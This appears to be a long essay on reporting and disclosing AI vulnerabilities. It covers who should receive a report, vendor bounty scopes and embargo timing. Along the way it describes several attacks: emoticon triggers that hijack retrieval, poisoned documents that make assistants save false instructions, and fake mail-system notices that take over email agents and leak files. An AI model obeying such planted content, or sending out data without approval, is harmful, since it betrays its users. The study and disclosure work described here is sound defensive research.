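The weaknesses in retrieval and memory have no complete cure, but a vendor may still be able to use a report about them. Vendors sometimes seem to accept the argument that they can't. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) quotes an OpenAI policy that describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". But OpenAI was explaining why such issues are a poor fit for a bug bounty, which doesn't mean it has no use for the information. The researchers who reported a jailbreak in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) called findings like theirs "inherently complex to fix", and OpenAI's support staff still passed the report to the teams responsible.

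Large vendors can also act on an attack that has no obvious patch. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) introduced a new class of attacks on the safeguards around deployed models. The researchers tested the attack on two companies' systems, and both companies then reproduced it with the UK's AI Security Institute and began work on mitigations.

A weakness in semantic retrieval shows what a partial mitigation can look like and who might be able to install it. In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted five texts in each of three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Each planted text contained an emoticon, a small face made of punctuation marks. When a question contained the same emoticon, the search returned the planted texts almost every time, even if they were unrelated to the question. The search never returned them for questions without the emoticon.

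Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way embedding models represent text. An emoticon is rare in the training data, so its numerical representation lies far from those of ordinary words and can dominate the representation of the whole question. Putting it at the start also changes the position of every word after it, which these models take into account. The attack worked on all seven embedding models they tested, and larger models were more susceptible. It therefore meets the previous section's tests for a general weakness.

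Zhou and colleagues found no cure, but they did find ways to reduce the risk:

- Having a language model rewrite each question in five ways removed the emoticons. The attack's success rate fell from about 100% to zero on the two collections where they tried this. The drawback is the cost of the extra rewriting and searching.
- A detector trained to recognise text with planted emoticons was right 99.22% of the time. It doesn't cover other rare symbols, and its errors could add up. If it wrongly flagged 0.78% of ordinary texts, it would flag about 21,000 in the smallest collection along with the five planted ones.
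- Training embedding models on more of these symbols might make them less sensitive. Zhou and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it.

Only the makers of embedding models can do the retraining, but a company that runs a search system could add the rewriting step itself. Zhou and colleagues wrote that they "will email the manufacturers of the models used in this paper". They were right to plan this, but the statement isn't evidence that any manufacturer received a warning. Their plan also left out the companies that run the search systems, which could have acted soonest.

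When an attack has no complete fix, the finder shouldn't expect a patch date, and it makes little sense to wait to publish until the weakness is gone. But the finder still has to ask whether the vendor could make the attack rarer, harder or less damaging.

### "No particular vendor is at fault"

Owiredu-Ashley's statement also contains a version of this argument, since it describes the framings as "not specific to any implementation of the affected models". The argument is that private reports are for vendors that have made an unusual mistake, and no vendor has made one here because the whole industry uses the same design.

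The finder sends a private report to whoever can protect users, whether or not they caused the problem, so the report is not an accusation. In the invented case, the developer told its assistant to save useful facts, as many competent developers would, but only that developer can change the rule about what the assistant saves. Similarly, *GitInject* describes its countermeasures as taking little effort and available to any maintainer who knows to apply them, so maintainers can benefit from a report even if they aren't at fault.

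The absence of fault matters for fairness between companies. If a weakness affects a dozen products, telling only one vendor in advance gives it an unjustified head start. Kohno and colleagues raise a similar worry about peer review, where a company might learn of a vulnerability early merely because one of its employees sits on the committee reviewing the paper. It is therefore sensible to give every affected vendor the same notice. Fairness is also a reason not to single out one product in a paper's title or press release when its competitors failed in the same way.

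### When a patch is impossible

Kohno and colleagues examined an extreme hypothetical version of the problem, in which researchers find a vulnerability in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can update the device, and patients are still receiving it. The scenario assumes that no attacker will ever use the vulnerability, even if it becomes public, and that other engineers would learn nothing from it. A limited warning to doctors would leak, so the researchers must tell everyone or no one.

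Kohno and colleagues analysed the choice from a utilitarian and a Kantian perspective. A utilitarian, who judges an action by its effect on people's well-being, would keep quiet. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but if told, some patients would refuse it or have it removed out of fear, and others would keep it and worry. Since no attack will happen, telling them does only harm. On a Kantian view, which starts from duties and rights, the researchers should disclose. Patients have a right to give informed consent to what is in their bodies, and silence violates that right, even if most of them would rather not know. Kohno and colleagues do not take a side. They want to help people notice when they disagree because they are reasoning from different principles.

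The example is awkward for anyone who relies on the argument that no vendor can fix the problem. No vendor is left to notify, but the researchers still face a serious moral question because the patients may have a claim to the information. The lack of a patch can make it pointless to write to the manufacturer, but it doesn't settle what the researchers owe to users.

The utilitarian case for silence also depends heavily on the stipulations of the implant case, most of which fail for retrieval and memory attacks. The chance of an attack is not zero, and other developers can learn from the finding. Most importantly, a company that hears about the attack has better options than giving up its assistant. It can restrict who adds documents to the knowledge base, or turn off memory for some tasks. In the implant case, all the harm came from people reacting to a risk they could reduce only by losing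 the implant's benefit.

Telling people could still do harm if it helped attackers. Kohno and colleagues note that, once exploitation is possible, a utilitarian has to estimate how likely it is with and without disclosure. They add that the rights-based view changes too, because people whose devices attackers compromise as a result of publication also have rights. Some of the relevant facts are hard to find out, such as whether attackers already know about the weakness or whether publication would make them more confident about using it. These are good reasons to be careful about what to publish, but much weaker reasons not to report the weakness privately to someone who can help.

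### The costs of notice

Vendors have to read each report, reproduce the attack and decide whether it differs from earlier ones. If everyone who finds a new jailbreak wording writes to every model vendor, staff will spend much of their day confirming what they already know, and a report about something new may wait longer. Reporting also burdens small research teams. Owiredu-Ashley worked alone and without institutional funding, and requiring separate, well-documented reports for dozens of vendors would discourage people in that position from doing the work at all.

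Telling vendors may also change nothing. In the study of prompt leaking, in which attackers extract an application's hidden instructions, all six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, but the problem remained unresolved.

The most serious objection to telling vendors first is that it delays the warning to the people who run the systems. *GitInject* released its attack scenarios after an agreed disclosure period, which gave vendors a chance to respond before anyone published working payloads. But countermeasures were already available and easy to apply, so an earlier warning might have protected the maintainers who would have used them. When vendors can't remove a weakness, the delay may last for months and end with no fix.

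This is mainly an objection to long embargoes. A finder can notify vendors and publish a general warning on the same day, or tell operators about a safe setting while keeping the payloads private. The objection about triage time is harder to answer because it applies even to reports without an embargo. The best answer is to send fewer, more specific reports. A vendor gains little from a general announcement that memory poisoning exists, and more from a log showing that its own assistant saved a false instruction.

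In rare cases, private notice makes users less safe. Kohno and colleagues imagine a company that ignores security and would sue to stop publication. If the researchers tell it first, it won't write a patch and its users will never hear about the vulnerability. They also imagine a company that would start on a patch immediately but still sue the researchers. In that case, notice protects users but harms the researchers, and a disclosure rule should treat that harm as serious. Reporting through a coordinator, or anonymously, may reduce it.

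### A decision rule

The finder should make the decision separately for each possible recipient. A rough way to think about the benefit of telling one is

benefit = n × m × e × s

Here n is the chance that the report tells the recipient something new and useful, m is the share of the harm that the recipient could prevent, e is the number of people exposed, and s is the expected harm to each of them if nobody acts. Nobody will know these values accurately, but the formula is still useful because the terms multiply. If any term is zero, the benefit is zero. A partial mitigation can still do a lot of good if it protects many people. Preventing a fifth of the harm for 50,000 people does as much good as preventing all of it for 10,000 people who face the same risk.

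The rule that follows has three outcomes:

- **The finder owes notice** when the report would probably tell the recipient something new, people are using the affected product, the recipient could reduce the risk, and a successful attack could cause serious harm, such as loss of private data or money.
- **Notice is optional** when all four conditions hold to some degree but at least one is weak. Examples are a fresh instance of a well-known attack that does little damage, or a result from a single run.
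- **Notice is pointless** when the recipient already has the same details, nobody uses the product any more, or the recipient can do nothing about the problem. The finder should then ask whether somebody else could act on the information.

If the possible harm is severe and the finder is unsure whether the attack is new, they should lean towards telling the vendor, because a redundant email does much less harm than a missed warning. If there is good evidence that a recipient would suppress the finding, the finder can go to a coordinator or warn users directly.

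Reasonable people could score the published cases differently, but the rule gives roughly these results:

| Finding | What was new to vendors | What they could do | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley: four jailbreaks on three models | The exact prompts | A little, on thin evidence | Optional |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed: jailbreaks on 36 models | Working prompts, some using new combinations | Test and train defences on them | Owed for models in wide use |
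| Zhou and colleagues: emoticons that control retrieval | The weakness itself | Retrain embedding models | Owed to the model makers, with a warning to operators |

In the invented case, the team owes a report to the developer of the assistant that sends data without asking. None of the three arguments for silence applies, and the developer meets every condition for notice. It probably doesn't know about the behaviour, it can add an approval step, and its customers could lose confidential files.

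Whether to disclose the false instructions depends on the group. Several papers already describe memory poisoning, so telling the four model vendors that the attack exists would be pointless. Sending them a short summary of the results for their models is optional, unless sorting the results by vendor shows that one vendor's model accounts for most of the failures. That vendor should then receive the summary, because it might be able to protect several assistants at once.

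The team should notify the developers of all seven assistants that saved the instruction. These developers may know about the class of attack without knowing that their own rules for saving memories allowed this instruction to be saved, and a stricter rule could stop some attacks, though not all. The false entries could also remain in memory after the planted document is removed. If the document reached the three assistants that saved nothing, the team can notify their developers but doesn't have to. If it didn't, the team has nothing to report about those assistants until it repeats the test.

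The companies that use these assistants have made no mistake and can't repair the software, but they decide who can add files to the knowledge base and may be able to inspect or clear saved memories. The research team can't write to all of them privately, so the companies will have to learn about the risk from the developers or from what the team publishes.

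## Finding the right recipients and what they do with a report

The research team in the invented case has decided to notify the developers of all seven assistants that saved the false instruction. One of these developers will also get a separate report about the missing confirmation step. The team still has to find out where to send the reports and who else could act on them, because an assistant usually contains parts from several suppliers. It also needs to know which reports vendors will accept, since many publish rules that exclude general weaknesses.

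### Who controls what

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent as three layers. The language model selects the agent's actions. An agent framework, such as the software library LangChain, assembles the model's input and runs its tool calls. The email service stores and sends messages. A workplace assistant with retrieval and memory also needs a database, possibly from yet another supplier, for documents and saved entries.

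| Recipient | What it controls | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | How readily the model follows or saves planted instructions |
| Maintainers of the agent framework | The code between the model and its tools | Default checks before a tool runs |
| Memory or database supplier | Storage and search of entries | Records of where each entry came from, access rights, tools for bulk deletion |
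| Developer of the assistant | Rules for saving, choice of tools, approval steps | Stricter saving rules, approval for outgoing data, removal of false entries |
| Company that uses the assistant | Who can add documents, which features are on | Access to the knowledge base, use of memory |
| Coordinator | Nothing in the product | Which vendors hear about the problem, and when |

Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest which layers matter most. Their attack is an email that imitates a notice from the mail system, such as a warning that the mailbox is full, and presents the attacker's request as the repair. It took over all 63 email applications they tested, whichever of six models the application used. The model affected only how many attempts the first success took, which averaged 1.41 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the email service made even less difference.

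Changing the code around the model did much more. In controlled trials, the attack worked 353 times out of 480. Wu and colleagues then added a check that compares the email's claim with the mail provider's records and blocks any action that the user's task doesn't call for. With this check, the attack failed in all 480 trials. They designed the check for this one attack, so it would probably be less effective against others. But a framework's maintainers or an application's developer could add something similar without waiting for a better model.

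Where a product keeps its memory also affects whether an attacker can tamper with it. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents, which write and run programs for their users. Three had persistent memory. One kept it in the project folder, where an attacker who could edit the project could plant text, although the attack also needed some action from the user. The other two kept it outside that folder, where this attacker couldn't reach it. A product's developer can move the memory out of the project folder without anyone else's help.

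Finders can't always see which parts an assistant contains. They can read the code if it is public, check the documentation, or ask the developer in the first report. They may then discover someone else who should receive the report. For example, if three of the seven assistants use the same open-source memory library, its maintainers could change a default setting for all three and for other products that the team never tested.

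Those other products will benefit only if their developers hear about the change. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,798 security advisories on GitHub and 4,033 bug bounty reports for open-source software. When a CVE identifier was late or missing, projects that depended on the vulnerable component didn't get the notice they needed. The team should therefore find out early who can issue an identifier for the library.

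### One weakness, many addresses

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 of them (36%), and only 18% mentioned AI in their rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) repeated these headline figures in a conference poster of the same title. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel. Companies that make AI applications typically had a channel but didn't mention AI in their rules. This complicates reports about memory, because the developers who control what an assistant saves are often in that group.

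Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, studied the problem from the reporter's side. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Researchers often didn't know the systems existed.
- The systems differed in what they accepted and how they classified it.
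- The forms asked for different information. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53.
- Recipients rarely passed reports on to others who needed them.
- Few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

The fourth problem matters most for a general weakness. Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A finder who tells one developer therefore can't assume the others will hear about it.

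Longpre and colleagues built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a reporter fill in one form and send it to several recipients. It works in four steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question leads to guidance on where to report it, and the tool doesn't accept the material.
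2. The form shows only the questions relevant to those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30.
3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server.
4. The tool suggests recipients from the products named in the report. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the report through the recipients' own software interfaces or official email addresses.

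This would save the team a lot of typing, and several of the intended recipients helped design it. There is little evidence yet that it improves what happens after a report arrives. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found before, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the difficulties the testers reported. They leave it to later work to test whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and to address flaws that spread through a supply chain, for example from a model to the products that call it. The invented case may include such a flaw, so the team would have to check the suggested recipients against its own list.

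A coordinator can do more than a form, because its staff can look for vendors the finder has missed. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, consider a disclosure large-scale if it involves five or more vendors. By that standard, the invented case is large-scale even without the model vendors. CERT/CC and its partners developed VINCE, an online platform for cases with many parties. In one case, about a weakness in Wi-Fi security, the finders had identified at least six vendors, and the number grew to 84 through VINCE. A coordinator can't make vendors act, though. In another case from the paper, about software that helps secure internet routing, five vendors released fixes, two didn't, and one stopped supporting its product.

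The companies that use the assistants need a different kind of message. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos distinguish disclosure, which means telling vendors about a new vulnerability, from notification, which means telling the people running a system about a known one. Notification can involve thousands of recipients, many with out-of-date contact details, and the results vary widely. After a 2014 campaign about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, 57% of the systems were fixed or protected. In a 2016 study of other network weaknesses, at most 18% were. The assistants' developers can already contact their customers, so the team should ask the developers to pass on any advice about restricting documents or clearing memories.

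It is better to write a common description of the mechanism and add a separate part for each recipient, with the logs from its own product and the document that worked on it. Sending everyone the complete report would tell each developer how its competitors had failed, and a leak from any one of them would expose them all. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester reached it and from what location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include this question, so the finder should add the information to reports sent through other forms.

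### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly included or excluded particular kinds of AI problem.

| Kind of problem | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to protected data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

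Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection is in scope 71% of the time, which is 10 of 14 mentions in a sample of 264 companies. Most companies don't state whether it is in scope, but some of them accept such reports in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection problem even though its policy didn't mention AI.

Memory poisoning has no row of its own, so the finder has to decide how to describe it. It is probably better to start with the consequence, because vendors were much more likely to accept a problem defined by the security rule it breaks than one defined by the technique. "An outsider can make the assistant send them confidential files" describes unauthorised access to data, which no policy in the sample excluded. "Memory poisoning through semantic retrieval" may describe the same test, but the person sorting reports could take it for a complaint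 about how language models work. The finder can claim a leak only after showing that the files leave the company. For the six assistants that only saved the instruction, the team can claim a loss of integrity but not a leak.

The rules OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March 2026 go further than most towards accepting this kind of attack. Its Safety Bug Bounty pays for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. One category covers text from an attacker that takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI may pay if there is a direct path to user harm and the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular harms.

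The 50% rule is harder to meet for an attack with several stages. If the stages are independent, the overall success rate is

overall rate = r × s × a

Here r is the chance that the search returns the planted document, s is the chance that the agent saves the instruction, and a is the chance that it later acts on it. If each stage works 79% of the time, the overall rate is about 49%, which is just too low. The announcement doesn't give a minimum number of runs. With the Wilson interval used earlier, nine successes in 10 runs or 15 in 20 would put the whole range above 50%.

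*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% rule "far too high of a burden" because a less reliable attack can still do serious damage. The objection is fair, since an attack that works 10% of the time would still be expected to succeed against 20 of 200 employees. The essay also quotes a more flexible passage from the programme's rules, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. A threshold may be a reasonable way to decide which reports to pay for, since it filters out one-off results, but falling below it is a poor reason for a finder not to send a report.

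### The demand for a discrete fix

The requirement for remediation steps is a bigger obstacle to reporting a general weakness. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying it wants to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". If the team reports that language models don't reliably separate instructions from information, the remedy might be new training methods or a different design, and nobody can yet write down the steps. The report would look like a request for a better product, however serious the harm. If the team instead reports that one assistant sends files without asking, it can propose an approval step and describe how to test it.

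The same experiment can therefore produce one report that qualifies and one that doesn't. This gives finders a reason to concentrate on the product defect, which helps that product's users. But finders may never report the general weakness to anyone, because each vendor rewards only the parts it can fix separately.

In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said it couldn't be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch it. The demand for impact is the easiest to defend, because a vendor that paid for every odd answer would have little time for serious problems. Calling the behaviour expected is less convincing, since a company can intend a design that turns out to be unsafe.

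Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, but not when someone plants a document to attack another person, so the two kinds of attack need separate consideration. The second reason applies to both, but it doesn't rule out a partial fix.

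A vendor that doesn't pay for reports of AI problems may still accept them. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI, GitHub and Cohere, that excluded AI problems from their reward programmes but provided another way to report them, such as a form or a safety email address. A finder whose report doesn't qualify for a reward can still use that route, and should keep a record of doing so.

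Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are all among the nine companies that Piao and colleagues classed as active supporters of AI reports, though their rules differ:

- **Google** had a separate reporting channel for abuse risks, which it described as "often inherent to product features". Longpre and colleagues found that its vulnerability programme distinguished four kinds of prompt attack and accepted three of them, with content violations going elsewhere.
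- **Microsoft** published a table for rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities and changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the sample. ITPro has also reported that Microsoft is expanding its bounty to all its products and even to third-party code, which could help with faults in shared components.
- **Anthropic** invited reports on model safety in Claude and expanded its bounty programme to improve its safeguards. Its vulnerability form also accepted anonymous reports.

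Most of these details come from policies that Piao and colleagues collected up to August 2025. They recorded 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, so the finder should read the vendor's current rules on the day of the report and save a copy.

### Legal protection for testing

Testing someone else's assistant may break its terms of service or, in some countries, the law. A safe harbour is a promise by a company not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors and found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Roughly a fifth of all the vendors, including those with no policy, offered one.

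HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard promise for AI testing in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, an organisation that adopts it agrees to:

- treat AI research in good faith as authorised
- refrain from legal action over that research
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it
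- support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over it.

The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. This seriously limits its value in the invented case, where one test involves an assistant from one company, a model from another and perhaps a database from a third. If the assistant's developer adopts the safe harbour, the model vendor can still object that the team broke its terms. The developer would have to support the researchers, but this wouldn't make them immune from legal action. The team should check the terms of each company whose system the test reaches. It can reduce the risk by using its own accounts, an invented knowledge base and outside addresses that it controls.

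Reporting to companies outside the technology industry can be riskier. In *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), researchers who had found flaws in payment systems said that such companies might still respond with legal threats. They began reporting those flaws to banking regulators instead of banks, which removed the threat and put pressure on the industry to fix the flaws. A finder who learns that a particular bank's assistant is exposed could go to a regulator too. Anonymous reporting is another option, but of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allowed it.

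### What happened to earlier reports

Published results suggest that many vendors won't reply to a finder's report. Wu and colleagues told 67 vendors about their email attack. All four framework vendors acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application vendors (29%) did. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, which show that an authorised organisation accepted each problem as a vulnerability, but not that users are safer. None of these vulnerabilities had been fixed when the paper appeared, so Wu and colleagues withheld the identifiers to avoid directing attackers to unfixed flaws.

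Lee and colleagues listed 15 security issues they had reported to the vendors of coding agents. Vendors fixed two and assigned them CVE identifiers. Both were errors in how an agent read commands, which are ordinary product defects with an obvious place to fix them. Another ten had been reported but had no further outcome. The remaining three appear in the paper's table as duplicates of earlier reports, though its text mentions only two.

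Two out of 15 also overstates the share of issues that vendors fixed, since Lee and colleagues left out those that vendors refused to fix because they considered the behaviour intended. They don't say how many they left out. If there were ten, the fixed share would fall from 13% to 8%. They explain that the vendors' security requirements largely didn't cover attacks that begin with an action by the user, such as searching the web. Indirect prompt injection often begins that way, so the omitted cases would probably have been the most informative about general weaknesses.

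The contact record in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* shows that the response to a report can depend heavily on the channel. The researcher, Thomas Rivasseau, wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful answer. He found no other place to report a jailbreak, so he wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses appeared on their papers. One replied and agreed to circulate the details. He sent OpenAI a report through its content form on 20 May and got a response within days. He sent Google two reports through Gemini's feedback function the same day and got no reply.

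This is only one finding at three companies, and it doesn't show which of them handles reports best. Google's silence could mean that the staff responsible for jailbreaks never saw the reports. Anthropic's silence is more surprising, given its stated interest in safety reports. Both cases suggest trying a second channel before concluding that a vendor isn't interested.

Vendors may respond better to reports of attacks on ordinary software, but the evidence is thin. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos include Trojan Source, a way of hiding malicious changes in a program's source code, among their large-scale disclosures. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson describe in *Talking Trojan* (2022) how the disclosure started with 13 vendors and reached 19 through VINCE. Boucher and other colleagues also reported an attack on commercial language-processing systems that used changes to text that readers couldn't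 see. Piao and colleagues say that this report got little response and that most providers didn't make fixes at the time. The contrast fits the idea that vendors respond better when they can see what to repair. But the figure of 19 counts all the vendors involved, whether or not they made repairs, so the two responses can't be properly compared.

In the invented case, the team should report the missing confirmation step through that developer's ordinary security channel, with a title that describes the leak and a suggested approval step. It should report the false instructions to CERT/CC and ask for help reaching all seven developers and the maintainers of any shared memory library. If the seven developers respond at the same rate as the email application vendors, about two will acknowledge the report, and there is roughly a 9% chance that none will. The team should therefore record the date,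 channel and contact for each message, and try another route to every developer that doesn't answer.

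## Choosing when to publish

An ordinary embargo ends when the vendor has released a patch and users have installed it. The finder then publishes the details. In the invented case, the vendor could patch the missing confirmation step, but the false instructions have no complete fix, so the research team needs another way to choose the publication date.

### What an embargo buys without a complete fix

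A vendor that can't fix a weakness can still use the time before publication to add partial mitigations, such as a stricter rule about what its assistant saves. It can search its logs for signs that someone has already used the attack, and set up monitoring to catch later attempts. It can also prepare a warning so that, on the day the details come out, customers get advice on restricting documents and checking saved memories.

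Developers do most of their work on a fix early in an embargo or not at all. A developer may need a few weeks to tighten and test a rule about what its assistant saves, but a longer embargo won't help if the developer has decided to do nothing. Meanwhile, companies that use the assistants don't know to take precautions, and an attacker may find the same technique. Each extra week of secrecy therefore tends to do less good than the one before, and at least as much harm.

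### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) is a published example of disclosure involving many vendors. It showed that someone watching a network can often tell the subject of an encrypted chatbot conversation. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message or the gap between messages, and these patterns differ by subject.

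McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms, even if other conversations outnumbered them by 10,000 to one. They acknowledge that this extrapolates far beyond the test data. They call the problem "an emergent vulnerability from widely adopted practices", which is "emergent" in the strict sense because the models, the word-by-word delivery and the encryption all work as intended.

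McDonald and Bar Or tested three partial remedies: adding random padding to each message, sending several words at once, and inserting fake messages. On versions of GPT-4o mini, where these remedies helped less than on most models, each lowered the attack's score from about 98% to between 93% and 95%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect attack. They still thought that padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques.

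McDonald and Bar Or began notifying vendors in June 2025. They report contacting 28 providers, but the number of companies may be lower, since their results cover 28 models from 11 hosts. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never answered repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or published in November.

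A 30-day embargo would have ended before any of the four known fixes, and a 90-day embargo before Microsoft's. The wait therefore probably protected many users, unless a shorter deadline would have made the vendors work faster. Both researchers work for Microsoft, the last of the four vendors to release a fix, which is relevant to judging their choice of date.

Five months of secrecy did not protect customers of the providers that did nothing, and it delayed a warning that could have helped them keep sensitive questions off public Wi-Fi. McDonald and Bar Or gave the willing vendors time to act, then published without waiting for the rest. This is a sensible approach to a general weakness, as long as the finder sets a latest publication date at the start.

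### Shorter deadlines for software bugs

Five months is long by the standards of ordinary software, where disclosure periods are getting shorter. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team would instead publish a fixed number of days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix existed. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's 90-day deadline.

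| Reports from | Starting | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 13 November 2026 | 90 days |
| Anthropic | 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest |
| Project Zero | 2 February 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero | 3 January 2028 | 30 days |

Both organisations rely on the rediscovery argument. An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and language models have made it easier for several people to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic argues that when one model finds a bug, someone using a different model is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can expect it to stay private for 90 days.

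Some recent cases support this. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online store and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a finder agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, but others who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours.

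The broader figures don't measure how often attackers rediscover a flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but duplicates would become more common if people simply sent more reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports a count of 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public list of findings, including 1,654 duplicates. Some of these may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice. Still, the tools that help honest researchers probably help attackers too.

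Another reason Silvanovich gives for ending the 30-day wait after a patch is that attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anand did this in half an hour for the web framework React. This matters less for an assistant that runs on its developer's servers, because outsiders can't compare the old code with the new.

#### Whether maintainers can keep up

The main objection concerns the people who write the fixes. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could also make them fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones, or stop trying to meet deadlines. Silvanovich cites these concerns as reasons for shortening the deadline in stages.

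She has also replied that volunteer projects fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for carefully prepared reports, but weaker evidence that they can meet it when many reports arrive from many sources. Maintainers had publicly fixed only 217 of the 5,276 distinct vulnerabilities in the count of Anthropic's findings by early November, though many entries were new and some maintainers had not yet received a report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 of the reports Anthropic had sent him and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Much of the burden therefore comes from sorting reports, and a longer deadline would spread that work out but not reduce it. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them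 many reports, and include a patch or mitigation where it can.

#### How far the comparison goes

These rules cover software bugs, so they apply to the invented case only by analogy. Project Zero's deadlines govern its own reports. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, and generally not reports outside researchers send to it. No one has required the research team to publish after 30 days or assured it that 30 days is fair.

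The analogy works well for the missing confirmation step, which is a software defect with a plausible fix, but only half of it applies to the false instructions. Other people can easily rediscover that attack, since published papers already explain the mechanism and a language model can help write new malicious documents. But Anthropic also justifies its shorter deadlines by pointing out that models can help develop fixes. This is less true of a general weakness, because a model that may be able to write a missing bounds check in minutes can't easily redesign how assistants across the industry decide what to remember.

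Anthropic makes an exception closer to this situation for flaws that require a change to a specification or an RFC, one of the documents that define how internet software communicates. Many companies build products to the same document, so the new wording has to be agreed before each company can change its product. Anthropic will work out a timetable with the vendor for these flaws. Its policy also covers patterns that affect many projects at once. In those cases, it aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support needed to respond before publication.

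Project Zero has also extended its deadline in a few cases, including to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which are weaknesses in the design of computer processors (Project Zero, 2019). Silvanovich says the team will continue to make rare exceptions.

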